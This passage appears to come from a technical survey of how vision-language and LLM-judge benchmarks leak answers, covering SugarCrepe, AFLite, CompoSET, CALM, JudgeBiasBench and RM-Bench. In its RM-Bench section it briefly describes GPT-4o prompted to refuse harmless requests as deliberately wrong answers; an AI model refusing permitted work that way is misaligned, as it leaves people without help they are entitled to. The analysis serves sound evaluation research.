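Before refinement, the plausibility score picks the true caption in 75 of the 100 items, and the grammar score does so in 65. Refinement leaves 50 items, and each score picks the true caption in 25 of them. Combining the scores doesn't help either. They pick the same caption in 20 of the 50 items, and that caption is the true one in ten.

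In practice, four cells would be too few, because the size of the gaps could still reveal the answer. If the positive gaps were mostly large and the negative ones small, a system could exploit the score by relying on it only when the gap was large. SugarCrepe uses a 100 by 100 grid, so each cell is only 0.02 wide and the items on the two sides have gaps of nearly the same size.

The final benchmark has 7,512 items. The grammar model scores 50.0% on every type of item and Vera between 49.2% and 49.6%, while people score 97% or more. The blind scores show that the procedure ran correctly, but they don't show whether the items contain other cues, because the items were selected using the same two models.

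### Training gains that mostly disappeared

Hsieh and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with and without altered captions to find out whether training on them had really improved the model. They tested both versions on captions altered by rules and on SugarCrepe, with two captions to choose from each time.

| Altered captions used in training | Rule-made test of the same kind | Closest part of SugarCrepe |
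|---|---|---|
| Word replaced | 77.1% → 94.5% | 84.8% → 88.3% |
| Words swapped | 68.8% → 94.5% | 70.8% → 76.2% |
| Negation added | 61.2% → 99.5% | 85.6% → 85.8% |

The clearest case is the swaps, where the gain fell from 26 points to 5 even though people score 99.5% on that part of SugarCrepe and the model had plenty of room to improve. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to spot artifacts. That probably explains most of the drop, but models also tend to do best on the kind of edit they trained on, even when the edit leaves no artifact. The negation result is weaker evidence, because recognising a false "no" is a different task from noticing an extra object.

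### Cues that the two scores miss

Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that implausibility and bad grammar may not be the only cues. People still wrote all the true captions and ChatGPT all the false ones, so signs of machine generation could distinguish them. Length could also be a cue, because when ChatGPT adds something to a caption, the false version is longer than the true one.

Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, audited 17 benchmarks of this kind. They scored SugarCrepe captions with the language model Llama 2 13B in two ways, by summing the log-probabilities of the words and by averaging them. Summing favours short captions because every extra word lowers the total, and averaging removes that advantage. They also trained a small caption model on only the text of web captions, then fine-tuned a copy on COCO captions.

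| Type of item | CLIP, with image | Llama, total | Llama, average | Caption model | Same, tuned on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute added | 68.2% | 93.6% | 51.6% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Object added | 77.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% | 97.5% | 98.1% |
| Attribute replaced | 80.0% | 59.0% | 55.3% | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| Relation replaced | 69.2% | 67.4% | 63.6% | 74.2% | 81.7% |
| Object replaced | 90.9% | 46.3% | 43.2% | 58.2% | 71.1% |
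| Attributes swapped | 64.0% | 69.5% | 71.5% | 76.7% | 78.8% |
| Objects swapped | 61.4% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 75.2% | 72.4% |
| Average | 72.9% | 70.9% | 52.5% | 78.8% | 82.3% |

Caption length explains much of the first two rows. A rule that picks the shorter caption should be right on nearly all the "added" items, and would average about 64% even if it guessed at random on the other five types. Refinement could not have fixed this. If the false caption is always longer, every length gap has the same sign, so the mirror cells are empty and balancing would delete all the items.

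The caption model also beat CLIP on swaps and replaced relations, where length is less likely to help. Tuning it on COCO raised its score on replaced objects by 13 points. The model may have learned the style of COCO's captions, or which objects tend to appear in COCO's photos. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects, so it can't show how much of the leak comes from ChatGPT's style.

Lin and colleagues had seen signs of the problem in 2023. Three ordinary language models scored between 41% and 67% on the parts of SugarCrepe, but BLIP, a captioning model, scored 71% to 77% when it was given random noise instead of images. A test without images may therefore miss artifacts that the same test would detect using a model that has read more captions.

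The latest evidence seems to favour SugarCrepe, but an overall score near 50% can hide large leaks that cancel out. In *Whispers from the Neighbors*, Vo, Shoer and Penamakuri (2026) report that the language model GPT-2 Large scores 44.4% on SugarCrepe, below chance, but 97% to 98% on ARO's shuffled captions. They treat SugarCrepe as the exception among the benchmarks they tested. Llama's average log-probabilities give almost the same overall score, about 45% when weighted by the number of items of each type, but the scores for individual types range from 16% to 72%. A score of 16% on a choice between two captions indicates a strong leak, because reversing the rule would give the right answer 84% of the time.

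Another of their baselines compared each caption with the captions of a random, unrelated photo and picked the one that was more similar to them. It was right 63% of the time on average, which suggests that the true captions look more like other COCO captions than the altered ones do. Vo and colleagues recommend reporting blind baselines beside every result of this kind so that readers can see such leaks.

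### For and against adversarial filtering

Adversarial refinement is a form of adversarial filtering, in which models that lack the intended ability help decide which items go into a dataset. According to *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version used for the commonsense datasets SWAG and HellaSwag replaced machine-written wrong answers that a classifier could easily reject.

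*WinoGrande* (2019) introduced AFLite, a version of adversarial filtering that needs less computation and removes items instead of rewriting them. AFLite uses a language model to convert every item into numbers, then trains many simple classifiers on different random parts of the data and tests each on the rest. It drops a batch of the most predictable items, those the classifiers most often get right, and repeats the training and testing on what remains.

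The main argument for AFLite is that nobody has to name the cue in advance, which matters most for generation signatures. SugarCrepe's builders balanced grammar and plausibility because they had noticed problems with them, whereas AFLite learns whatever helps predict the labels. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) reports that AFLite removes examples with biases nobody had previously identified.

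Filtering can also make a test depend more on visual input. Brown and colleagues removed 54% of the questions in VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos, using scores from a classifier that saw no video. A fine-tuned model's advantage from seeing the videos grew from 12.4 points to between 14.1 and 14.7, while removing the same number of questions at random left it at about 12. Filters that the researchers wrote by hand for each type of question raised the advantage to 16.7 points.

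The main argument against filtering is that it tunes a dataset to the models used as filters. Udandarao and colleagues retested SugarCrepe's grammar model, which averaged 52.7%, and two closely related models trained on other tasks, which averaged 67.8% and 68.5%. The related models did best on items with an added object, so they may have relied mostly on caption length. Flan-T5 XL, a larger language model, averaged 79.5%. But Flan-T5 had done poorly in Lin and colleagues' tests, so the results depend on how a blind model scores the captions as well as on which model is used.

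Filtering a dataset with the same models it tests causes a different problem. In *ConMe*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argued that SugarCrepe had become too easy because ChatGPT never saw the images and often wrote false captions that were unlikely for the scene. They had GPT-4V, which can see images, write harder questions about details that four weaker models had missed. They then discarded every question that all four answered correctly.

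Those four models scored 29 to 33 points lower on ConMe than on SugarCrepe, while three others, including GPT-4V itself, scored 11 to 15 points lower. InstructBLIP Flan-T5, one of the four, beat Idefics2 on SugarCrepe (91.4% to 85.5%) but scored below it on ConMe (58.5% to 70.1%). The new questions were hardest for the models that had shaped them, so ConMe can't fairly compare those four with the rest.

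Filtering also changes the data that remain. The hand-written filters for VSI-Bench removed 86% of one type of question and 2% of another. Removing predictable items can create new artifacts. For example, deleting every contradiction that contains "no" makes the word a sign that an item is not a contradiction. Filtering may also remove items that are predictable for good reasons, such as common knowledge, and keep wrongly labelled items because no classifier can predict their labels.

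Brown and colleagues recommend that, before release, builders train a blind model on part of the test set and test it on the rest, then review the questions it answers correctly and decide what to do about them. Their two versions of this check flagged largely different questions, so passing one gives only limited reassurance.

### Giving each false caption its own image

Several newer benchmarks are designed to make blind guessing useless, instead of filtering out the items where it succeeds. Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2024), in *BiVLC*, generated an image from each false SugarCrepe caption, so each caption is true of one image and false of the other. Lin and colleagues explain that if a model must get both images right to score a point, a blind model scores nothing, because it prefers the same caption each time and so gets one image wrong. This is a crossed design, because any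 feature of a caption appears equally often in right and wrong answers.

The remaining difference is that one image is a photo and the other is synthetic. Udandarao and colleagues note that generated images are easy to tell from real ones. A model could in principle pass by matching ChatGPT's caption with the artificial-looking image, and no test of captions alone would reveal this cue.

*CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) removed most of that difference. Its images are all synthetic, and each false caption comes with an edited copy of the original image in which, on average, 8% of the pixels have changed. In BiVLC and similar benchmarks, about 97% of the pixels differ. A model passes an item only if both correct pairings of image and caption score higher than both wrong ones. Random scoring would pass one item in six, or 16.7%.

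All 22 CLIP-style models scored below that. The best, a version of SigLIP-2, scored 13.9%, compared with 49.5% on BiVLC and 84.3% on SugarCrepe. Delisle and Perona conclude that much of the apparent progress was probably an artifact of benchmark design. Small edits in crowded scenes are hard to see, which could also lower scores. But the models scored 17% to 52% when one object changed colour, while 21 of the 22 scored 5.8% or less when two objects swapped colours. They could often detect a colour without matching it to the right object, which is the weakness these benchmarks were meant to measure.

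Other successors change only the captions. *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (2024) adds a second true caption and requires a model to rank both above the false one. This makes guessing harder, but a model could still use a cue that marks the false caption, unless the second true caption has it too. *HNC* (2026) describes training a text-only model on each version of the captions during construction and revising the rules when the model did too well. The paper reports that careless replacements produced giveaways such as a purple dog.

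*Auto-Comp* (2026) uses rules again because a language model can change a sentence's structure while rewriting it. ARO and CREPE applied their rules to captions of real photos, where swapping two words often produced nonsense. Auto-Comp starts from captions with a simple, controlled structure and swaps only the chosen elements, so the true and false captions have the same length and complexity.

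## JudgeBiasBench: length, formatting and tone added to the worse answer

Builders of caption benchmarks try to make the false caption look as natural as the true one, while builders of judge benchmarks usually make the worse answer longer, neater or more confident on purpose. As in the lobster example, a judge that penalizes the added feature then scores well without assessing which answer is better.

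### Emotional answers in CALM

An experiment in CALM, Ye and colleagues' 2025 framework, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. They had GPT-4-Turbo lengthen only the worse answer in each pair to test for length bias, and rewrite either answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone to test for emotional bias. The table shows how often two of the judges gave the same verdict before and after the rewrite.

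| Tone added | GPT-4o, better answer edited | GPT-4o, worse answer edited | ChatGPT, better answer edited | ChatGPT, worse answer edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 72.7% | 97.0% | 80.3% | 91.0% |
| Sad | 34.3% | 98.3% | 65.9% | 91.6% |
| Angry | 24.3% | 98.7% | 63.9% | 94.6% |
| Fearful | 35.5% | 98.7% | 63.9% | 92.3% |

GPT-4o and four of the other five judges changed most of their verdicts when the better answer sounded sad, angry or fearful. If Ye and colleagues had edited only the worse answers, GPT-4o would have seemed almost unaffected by emotional tone.

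Some of this dislike may be reasonable. In one published example, the question is whether "laughter" would be on a dictionary page headed "lever" to "litter". The angry version of the better answer tells the reader that this is "not rocket science", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched to the other answer because the tone might put people off. A human reader might well do the same. (Both answers also claim that "laughter" comes after "litter" in the alphabet, which Claude missed.)

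Five people checked the edits for both the intended change and unintended ones. By majority vote, at least 98% of the edited answers had the intended feature, and between 90% and 97% had no other bias (92.8% for lengthened answers). A check like this would catch an invented citation in a lengthened answer but would probably miss a corrected apostrophe.

### How JudgeBiasBench makes its pairs

In March 2026, Zhou and colleagues released JudgeBiasBench, which covers twelve biases. They drew 500 pairs for each bias from HelpSteer3-Preference, a large set of answer pairs that people have ranked. For every bias except length, they left out pairs in which the worse answer was more than twice as long as the better one.

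Seven of the biases concern surface features of an answer: its length, citations, formatting, assertiveness, flattery of the user, emotional tone and amount of concrete detail. For each of these, Gemini-2.0-Flash weakens or removes the feature in the better answer and adds it to the worse one, with instructions to change as little else as possible. In the paper's example for assertiveness, the better answer says that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, and the worse one says that 0.11 is "undoubtedly" greater.

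Editing both answers is better than editing only one, although opposite instructions may still leave different traces. Some of the seven features are also hard to separate from quality. Shortening the better answer or removing its concrete details may remove what made it better, but the label still comes from people who read the original.

For gender and race, Zhou and colleagues instead add a prefix such as "I am a woman" to the better answer and leave the worse one alone. For the last three biases, they leave both answers unedited. They tell the judge that most people prefer the worse answer, insert the words "wait, wait, wait" between the better answer and the worse one, or change the order of the two answers.

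For the seven surface features and the two identity cues, Gemini-2.5-Pro then judges the edited pairs. Zhou and colleagues keep only the pairs in which it still prefers the answer that people preferred. Of the 500 pairs per bias, 291 remain for length, 304 for formatting and 397 for emotional tone.

### The Bias Sensitivity Rate

The main score counts verdicts that the edit turned from right to wrong:

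Bias Sensitivity Rate = (pairs judged correctly before the edit and wrongly after it) / (pairs judged correctly before the edit)

Lower is better. The table gives the rates in per cent for some of the 18 judges.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Emotional tone | Gender | Race | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 5.5 | 10.3 | 12.7 | 10.2 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 8.3 | 18.9 | 25.5 | 12.3 |
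| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.2 | 42.2 | 12.3 | 22.0 | 28.8 | 26.9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 22.3 | 16.3 | 21.7 | 35.2 |
| Prometheus-7B | 51.2 | 53.2 | 51.4 | 27.8 | 30.1 | 42.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama) | 15.5 | 20.4 | 4.7 | 15.2 | 21.1 | 11.4 |

Skywork is a reward model. Reward models score one answer at a time, so the three tests that depend on order or context don't apply to them, and their overall rates cover only nine biases.

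None of these judges is newer than mid-2025, and GPT-3.5-Turbo is much older, so the rates are weak evidence about current models, which probably do better. On similar data from Yin and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right answer in 97.6% of the formatting pairs and 94.0% of the length pairs without being warned about bias.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models resist bias better than models fine-tuned as judges, and suggest that fine-tuning may encourage reliance on surface features. Prometheus fits this conclusion, but it is also small and fairly old. A fairer comparison gives the opposite result. Selene, a judge built on Llama 3.1 8B, has a rate of 23.9, compared with 31.6 for Llama 3.1 8B itself.

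The rate also counts changes of mind that have nothing to do with the edit. Suppose a judge is always right on 60 of 100 pairs, always wrong on 10, and guesses on the other 30. It starts with 75 correct verdicts, 15 of them by luck. If it judges the same pairs again with nothing changed, it will lose about half of the lucky ones:

7.5 / 75 = 10%

This judge has no bias, yet its rate is about the same as Claude-3.7-Sonnet's. Its accuracy stays at 75% because it also guesses right on about 7.5 pairs it first got wrong, but the rate doesn't count those pairs.

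Claude's results can't all be noise of this kind. Its rate is 22.1 for formatting but only 1.7 for concrete detail, and the second figure should be much higher if random changes added ten points to every subset. Small differences between judges are harder to interpret, because some judges may be less consistent than others.

In CALM, Ye and colleagues measured ordinary inconsistency by having each judge look at the unchanged pairs a second time. GPT-4-Turbo kept its verdict on 84.6% of pairs when one answer gained a fake citation and on 85.6% when nothing changed, so ordinary inconsistency accounted for nearly all of the roughly 15% of verdicts that changed after a fake citation was added. For ChatGPT the figures were 66.2% and 90.6%, so the citations had a large effect.

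Zhou and colleagues report neither this control nor a neutral rewrite. A neutral rewrite would be more informative because it would measure a judge's inconsistency together with any effect of Gemini's wording. Tests of reward models need one too. These models give identical text the same score every time, but any change of wording can shift the scores slightly and reverse the ranking of two answers with similar scores.

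### A rule that needs no question

The rule "pick the answer without the feature" should be right nearly every time in the seven surface subsets, just as picking the shorter answer is right in the lobster example. Two people checked 100 of the edited pairs and found that the feature had been successfully added in 95 of them, so the rule would apply to nearly all pairs.

On the gender and race pairs the same rule is always wrong, because the cue is on the better answer. Reward models face 2,380 surface pairs and 624 identity pairs. If every edit worked, a reward model that followed the rule throughout would have an accuracy of

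2,380 / 3,004 = 79%

If an off-the-shelf judge favors long answers, adding length to the worse answer makes the judge more likely to choose wrongly, as the builders intended. Its errors are then evidence of a preference for the length or for something else the rewriter added with it.

Low rates are harder to interpret. Most judges did well on emotional tone, which Gemini added to the worse answer in every pair. CALM's results suggest that some of these judges would have done badly if Gemini had added it to the better answer.

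The same problem affects tests of methods for removing bias. Yin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 criticise its own verdicts, and report that this never turned a right verdict on the citation pairs into a wrong one. They take this as evidence that the judge didn't over-correct. But every citation in their data is attached to a wrong answer, so over-correction could only have raised the judge's score.

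The formatting pairs provide some evidence that judges warned about a feature don't simply reject the answer that has more of it. A warning about formatting slightly lowered the accuracy of all three judges, for example from 97.6% to 96.8% for Claude. If the warning had made them reject whichever answer had more formatting, they should have scored close to 100%.

### Training that raises accuracy above the originals

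A judge trained on similar data can learn from the labels that the answer with the added feature is the worse one. Zhou and colleagues built such data to make judges more robust. They took questions from an existing training set and had GPT-4o write extra wrong answers that contained subtle errors and emphasised a surface feature or an identity cue. They left the right answers unchanged. GPT-4o then checked that the right answer was still the better one.

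They used this data to train two kinds of judge. One writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and they rewarded it during training whenever the verdict matched the label. The other is a reward model, which learned to score the right answer above both the ordinary wrong answer and GPT-4o's. The table's "right to wrong" and "wrong to right" columns are approximate figures calculated from the accuracies and the Bias Sensitivity Rate. JudgeBench is a separate test of hard questions with objectively correct answers.

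| Judge and training data | Original pairs | Perturbed pairs | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen judge, no further training | 71.7% | 61.4% | 19.3% | 9.0% | 37.1% |
| Qwen judge, ordinary pairs | 73.1% | 64.9% | 15.1% | 6.9% | 53.4% |
| Qwen judge, with bias data | 72.1% | 77.4% | 7.8% | 13.1% | 49.7% |
| Qwen reward model, ordinary pairs | 74.3% | 58.4% | 22.6% | 6.7% | 62.3% |
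| Qwen reward model, with bias data | 75.5% | 80.5% | 9.2% | 14.2% | 58.3% |
| Llama reward model, with bias data | 77.2% | 83.7% | 7.2% | 13.7% | 56.6% |

Training on the bias data greatly reduced the number of verdicts that the edits turned from right to wrong. But the trained judges did better on the perturbed pairs than on the originals, and one would expect them to do about equally well on both if they had only learned to ignore the features. The Llama reward model got 22.8% of the original pairs wrong, and about three-fifths of those errors disappeared when the edits removed the feature from the better answer and added it to the worse one.

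The judges may have learned to treat the features as signs of a worse answer, which they are in GPT-4o's data. Zhou and colleagues warn that too much of this data can "encourage overfitting to bias-related attributes". When they gave the Qwen judge as many biased pairs as ordinary ones, its score on another general benchmark, RMB, fell from 61.6% to 53.2%.

The edits may also have made the pairs easier to judge. An invented citation or a paragraph of empty flattery is a real flaw, so a careful judge should more easily reject an answer that contains one.

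The filter pushes accuracy in the same direction, because it keeps a pair only if Gemini-2.5-Pro gets the *edited* version right. A pair is kept when the edit happens to make the better answer more clearly better, but is more likely to be removed if the edit makes the choice harder. The original versions weren't filtered this way, so even a judge with no bias could score higher on the perturbed pairs.

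The Qwen judge lost 8.2 points on the perturbed pairs after ordinary training and gained 5.3 after training with the bias data. Easier pairs and filtering can't explain this gap between the training runs, because every judge was tested on the same pairs. But they could explain why a judge that had only learned to ignore the features ended up above its original score. The overall accuracies therefore don't show whether the judges learned to ignore the features or to penalize them.

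The gender and race pairs could help to settle it. In the training data, GPT-4o put identity cues on the worse answer, while in the test they are on the better one. A judge that had learned to dislike the cues would do badly on these two subsets. Zhou and colleagues don't report results by bias for the trained judges, and the overall rate allows either reading. The Llama reward model's rate was 9.3. It could have had that rate on all nine subsets, or it could have had a rate of 2 on the seven surface subsets and 37 on the two identity subsets:

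(2,380 × 2% + 624 × 37%) / 3,004 ≈ 9.3%

A rate of 37 wouldn't be unusual. One of the Llama-based reward models that Zhou and colleagues tested without this training had rates of 32.5 for gender and 39.3 for race. The overall rate does rule out a reward model that always chose the answer without the cue, since its rate would be around 20.

The evidence from other benchmarks is mixed. Compared with training on ordinary pairs, training on the bias data lowered the Qwen judge's JudgeBench score by 3.7 points and the Qwen reward model's by 4.0. This could be because correct answers to hard questions are often long or detailed and the models had learned to penalize such answers. But the Qwen judge still did far better on JudgeBench than before any training, and when Zhou and colleagues trained a reward model with a different loss function, the bias data raised the score.

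On RM-Bench, which presents both right and wrong answers in every style, the Qwen reward model's score rose from 67.5% to 71.3%, while the Qwen judge's fell from 61.8% to 59.3%. The rise is evidence that the reward model does not strongly penalize formatting, though an average over styles could hide a drop on some of them.

Zhou and colleagues also compare their data with OffsetBias, a 2024 training set that likewise pairs good answers with attractive but seriously flawed ones and has a small companion test set, EvalBiasBench. The Qwen judge trained with OffsetBias scored 74.8% on the original pairs and 66.9% on the perturbed ones, so it gained little robustness. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because OffsetBias doesn't model the different biases explicitly. That may be right, but they built their own training data around the same list of biases as their test, so the comparison partly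 measures how closely each training set resembles JudgeBiasBench.

### What the filter keeps

Zhou and colleagues have a good reason to filter, because a rewrite can turn the worse answer into the better one. In one of their examples, a user writes "I want to argue with you", and the better answer agrees and asks for a topic. The rewriter was supposed to add attractive formatting to the worse answer but produced a useful guide to arguing well, so the filter discarded the pair.

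The paper reports two pieces of evidence for the filter. A reward model trained on data that had not gone through GPT-4o's check did worse on JudgeBiasBench and on most of the general benchmarks. Two doctoral students also read 100 of the test pairs that had passed the filter and agreed that the original ranking still held in 97 of them. The weakest result was for formatting, where it held in 14 of 16.

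The students saw the original label beside each pair, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. They also read only pairs that had passed, so their check can't show how many of the discarded pairs were faulty.

The filter removed 35% of the gender pairs and 41% of the race pairs, even though the only edit was a short prefix that has no bearing on the content. It removed only slightly more of the length pairs, 42%. In many cases, Gemini-2.5-Pro must have disagreed with the human ranking for reasons other than a change in the answer's quality. It may have had a different opinion of the original answers, or it may have reacted to the prefix, which would be the bias under test. Running the filter on the unedited pairs would show how often Gemini disagreed with the human ranking before the edits.

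The filter model's own biases also affect which pairs remain. *Judging the Judges* found that the filter model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is strongly biased toward Markdown and longer answers. If formatting or length causes it to misjudge an edited pair, the filter discards that pair, even though it may be a good test of the bias. The length and formatting subsets are among those that lost the most pairs. The remaining pairs would understate these biases, especially in judges with the same biases as Gemini. Gemini 2.5 Pro would look nearly perfect on the filtered subsets, and Zhou and colleagues sensibly left Gemini models out of the comparison.

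*BiasScope* (2026) filters in the opposite direction. It makes ten biased versions of each of the 620 pairs in JudgeBench, then uses Qwen3-32B for adversarial filtering, which favours pairs that the model gets wrong. People then check that the errors came from bias, which is especially useful because a model's errors also include pairs with a wrong label. This method keeps the pairs that JudgeBiasBench would throw away, but it probably makes the benchmark hardest for Qwen3-32B and related models.

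### Pairs in which neither answer is better

*Judging the Judges* avoids the leak by using pairs that should end in a tie. For formatting, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 answers in Markdown and again in plain prose with the same content. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The score is

share of verdicts for Markdown − share of verdicts for prose

so random choices tend to cancel out, whereas they raise the Bias Sensitivity Rate. A dislike of Markdown also shows up, as a negative score. The main loophole is that a judge that calls everything a tie would score a perfect zero.

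Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3 70B 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10. The preference for Markdown depended heavily on the topic. Claude and Gemini Pro scored 1.00 on mathematics, choosing Markdown every time, but on creative writing Claude scored zero and GPT-4o scored −0.45.

These scores are higher than the formatting rates in JudgeBiasBench, but they measure something different. When two answers have the same content, even a slight preference for one format can decide every verdict, whereas in JudgeBiasBench the preference has to outweigh a difference in quality. Claude-3.7-Sonnet's formatting rate of 22.1, its highest among the twelve biases, seems compatible with a strong preference that differences in quality usually outweigh.

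Markdown may also make some answers easier to read, so a preference for it may not be entirely a bias. To test this, the study's author and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for four of the judges and 53% for GPT-4o. The author takes this as confirmation that the judges are biased, but the evidence is only 60 verdicts from two people, who agreed on just 53% of the pairs. The author also suggests elsewhere that the judges' strong preference for Markdown on technical topics may reflect a real advantage in readability. A larger human study, split by topic, would help show how much of the preference is bias.

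In the length pairs, the rewriter often failed to change even the target feature. Gemini 2.5 Flash was supposed to expand 50 short answers, but 16 of its expansions were shorter than the originals. The first scoring assumed that the answer in a fixed position was always the longer one, which distorted the results. The revised version counts the words instead. One summary in the paper still says that all five judges prefer concise answers, although three of them clearly prefer longer ones in the corrected scores. Claude's preference for shorter answers is small enough that, with 50 pairs, it could be due to chance.

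In another 25 pairs, the better answer was the longer one. A program cut long, complete answers to about 40% of their length, and the judges preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases. A judge that always picked the shorter answer would have scored zero, so the judges weren't simply doing that, a possibility JudgeBiasBench can't rule out. The test is easy, though, because an answer that stops less than halfway through is obviously incomplete.

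Prompting for more careful reasoning had mixed effects. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step made it favour longer answers, moving its length score from −0.04 to 0.26. The same kind of prompt raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87% on LLMBar, an older benchmark in which the worse answer is often superficially appealing.

LLMBar also shows that a remedy can look good or bad depending on whether the labels include ties. A common remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, with the answers in both orders, and call a tie if the verdicts differ. This raised agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 points on ordinary answer pairs, where people had declared a tie 24% of the time. It lowered the accuracy of all five judges, by up to 11 points, on LLMBar, where one answer is always better and so a tie is always wrong.

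## RM-Bench: every style given to both right and wrong answers

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), an older benchmark for reward models, avoids the one-sided design of JudgeBiasBench. It includes both the right and the wrong answer to each question in the same three styles, and compares every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one.

### Where the wrong answers come from

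GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, but the wrong ones came about differently in each area.

| Area | Right answer | Wrong answer | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | GPT-4o's answer to a factual question | The same answer after GPT-4o had introduced a factual error | 129 or 183 |
| Maths | A GPT-4o solution with the correct result | Another GPT-4o solution with a wrong result | 529 |
| Code | A GPT-4o program that passes its tests | Another GPT-4o program that fails them | 228 |
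| Safety, harmless request | A helpful answer from GPT-4o | A refusal from GPT-4o, instructed to be over-cautious | 157 |
| Safety, harmful request | A refusal from GPT-4o | A harmful answer from an "uncensored" version of Llama 3.1 8B | 284 |

The maths and code pairs are the cleanest because no one asked GPT-4o to make a mistake. It answered each question several times, and Liu and colleagues kept one correct and one incorrect answer for each. For the chat pairs, people checked that the right answer was correct and that the wrong one contained an error.

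The paper gives two different counts for chat items, 183 and 129. Its published chat accuracies are multiples of 1/549, which fits 183 items with three comparisons each. *AdaJudge* (2026) reports about 1,330 benchmark items in total, which fits 129 chat items. Newer scores may therefore come from a smaller chat set than the original ones.

GPT-4o usually writes long answers with Markdown, so the original answers served as the most elaborate version. GPT-4o then removed the Markdown to make a detailed plain version, and summarised that to make a short one. In one example, the short right answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the short wrong answer says quantum entanglement. (The label is debatable, because the cat in the thought experiment does become entangled with a radioactive atom.)

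### The grid

Three right answers and three wrong ones make nine comparisons for each question:

| | Wrong: short | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right: short** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Right: detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Right: detailed, Markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

Easy accuracy is the average over the three cells where the right answer has the more elaborate style. Normal accuracy covers the cells where the styles match, and hard accuracy covers the cells where the wrong answer is more elaborate. The overall score is the average of these three accuracies, with equal weight for chat, maths, code and safety.

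A judge that looks only at style can't beat chance on the whole grid. If it prefers Markdown to short answers, it is right when the right answer has the Markdown and wrong in the mirror-image cell. The six easy and hard cells form three such pairs, and the judge wins exactly one cell in each. In the three normal cells it can only guess, so its accuracy is

(3 + 3 × ½) / 9 = 50%

whichever styles it prefers. This is a crossed design. The difference between easy and hard accuracy then gives a measure of reliance on style: 100 points for a judge that always picks the more elaborate answer, −100 for one that always picks the plainer, and about zero for one that ignores style.

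### What reward models scored

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The table shows five of them and a newer model whose scores come from *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026).

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward (Llama 3.1 8B) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 42.4 | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 24.9 | 69.5% |
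| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | −11.9 | 64.8% |
| SteerLM-70B | 48.3% | 54.9% | 54.3% | −6.0 | 52.5% |
| Tulu 2.5 13B (Chatbot Arena data) | 87.0% | 54.2% | 15.5% | 71.5 | 52.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3 8B) | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 21.8 | 82.6% |

The first Skywork model had the best overall score in 2024, but it and 12 others in the top 20 were right less than half the time when the wrong answer was more elaborate. A judge that always chose the more elaborate answer would score zero on this hard part, so even a score of 46.6% means that the judge often chose by content despite the style. Liu and colleagues instead compare these results with the 50% expected from random guessing.

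That figure is an average across areas with very different results. Skywork's hard accuracy was 33.9% on chat, 28.4% on maths and 30.7% on code, which implies about 93% on safety. A refusal and a set of instructions for robbing a bank differ so much that style hardly matters. The gap therefore depends on how clearly the answers differ in content as well as on how strongly the model prefers a style.

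Opposite preferences can also cancel out. SteerLM-70B's gap was −27.5 points on chat and +24.0 on maths, so it looks nearly neutral in the table.

The newer Skywork model was trained on 26 million preference pairs, selected from a pool of 40 million. Its gap is about half that of the 2024 model, and its normal accuracy is 11 points higher, so it seems both better at judging content and less dependent on style. The comparison is rough because the two were built on different base models and may have been tested on different chat items.

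Some evidence suggests that reward models with higher RM-Bench scores train better chat models. Liu and colleagues used four reward models to train four chat models and compared the reward models' scores with the chat models' results on maths, code and safety tasks. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench, an older benchmark of ranked pairs. But they used hard accuracy for maths and safety and normal accuracy for code, and choosing different measures for different tasks can inflate a correlation.

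### Hard accuracy on its own

In the hard part, the right answer always has the plainer style, so the rule "pick the plainer answer" would score 100% there, as it would on JudgeBiasBench's formatting pairs. A developer who reports only hard accuracy loses the grid's protection against this shortcut.

Wang and colleagues trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B on about 75,000 preference pairs, then estimated how giving each pair more weight would affect the model's losses on the easy, normal and hard parts of RM-Bench. They chose weights meant to raise the easy loss and lower the hard loss, and retrained the model.

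| Gemma reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| Reweighted training | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |

Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points, easy accuracy fell by 14.0 points, and the overall score barely moved. The model relied less on style, as intended, but was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

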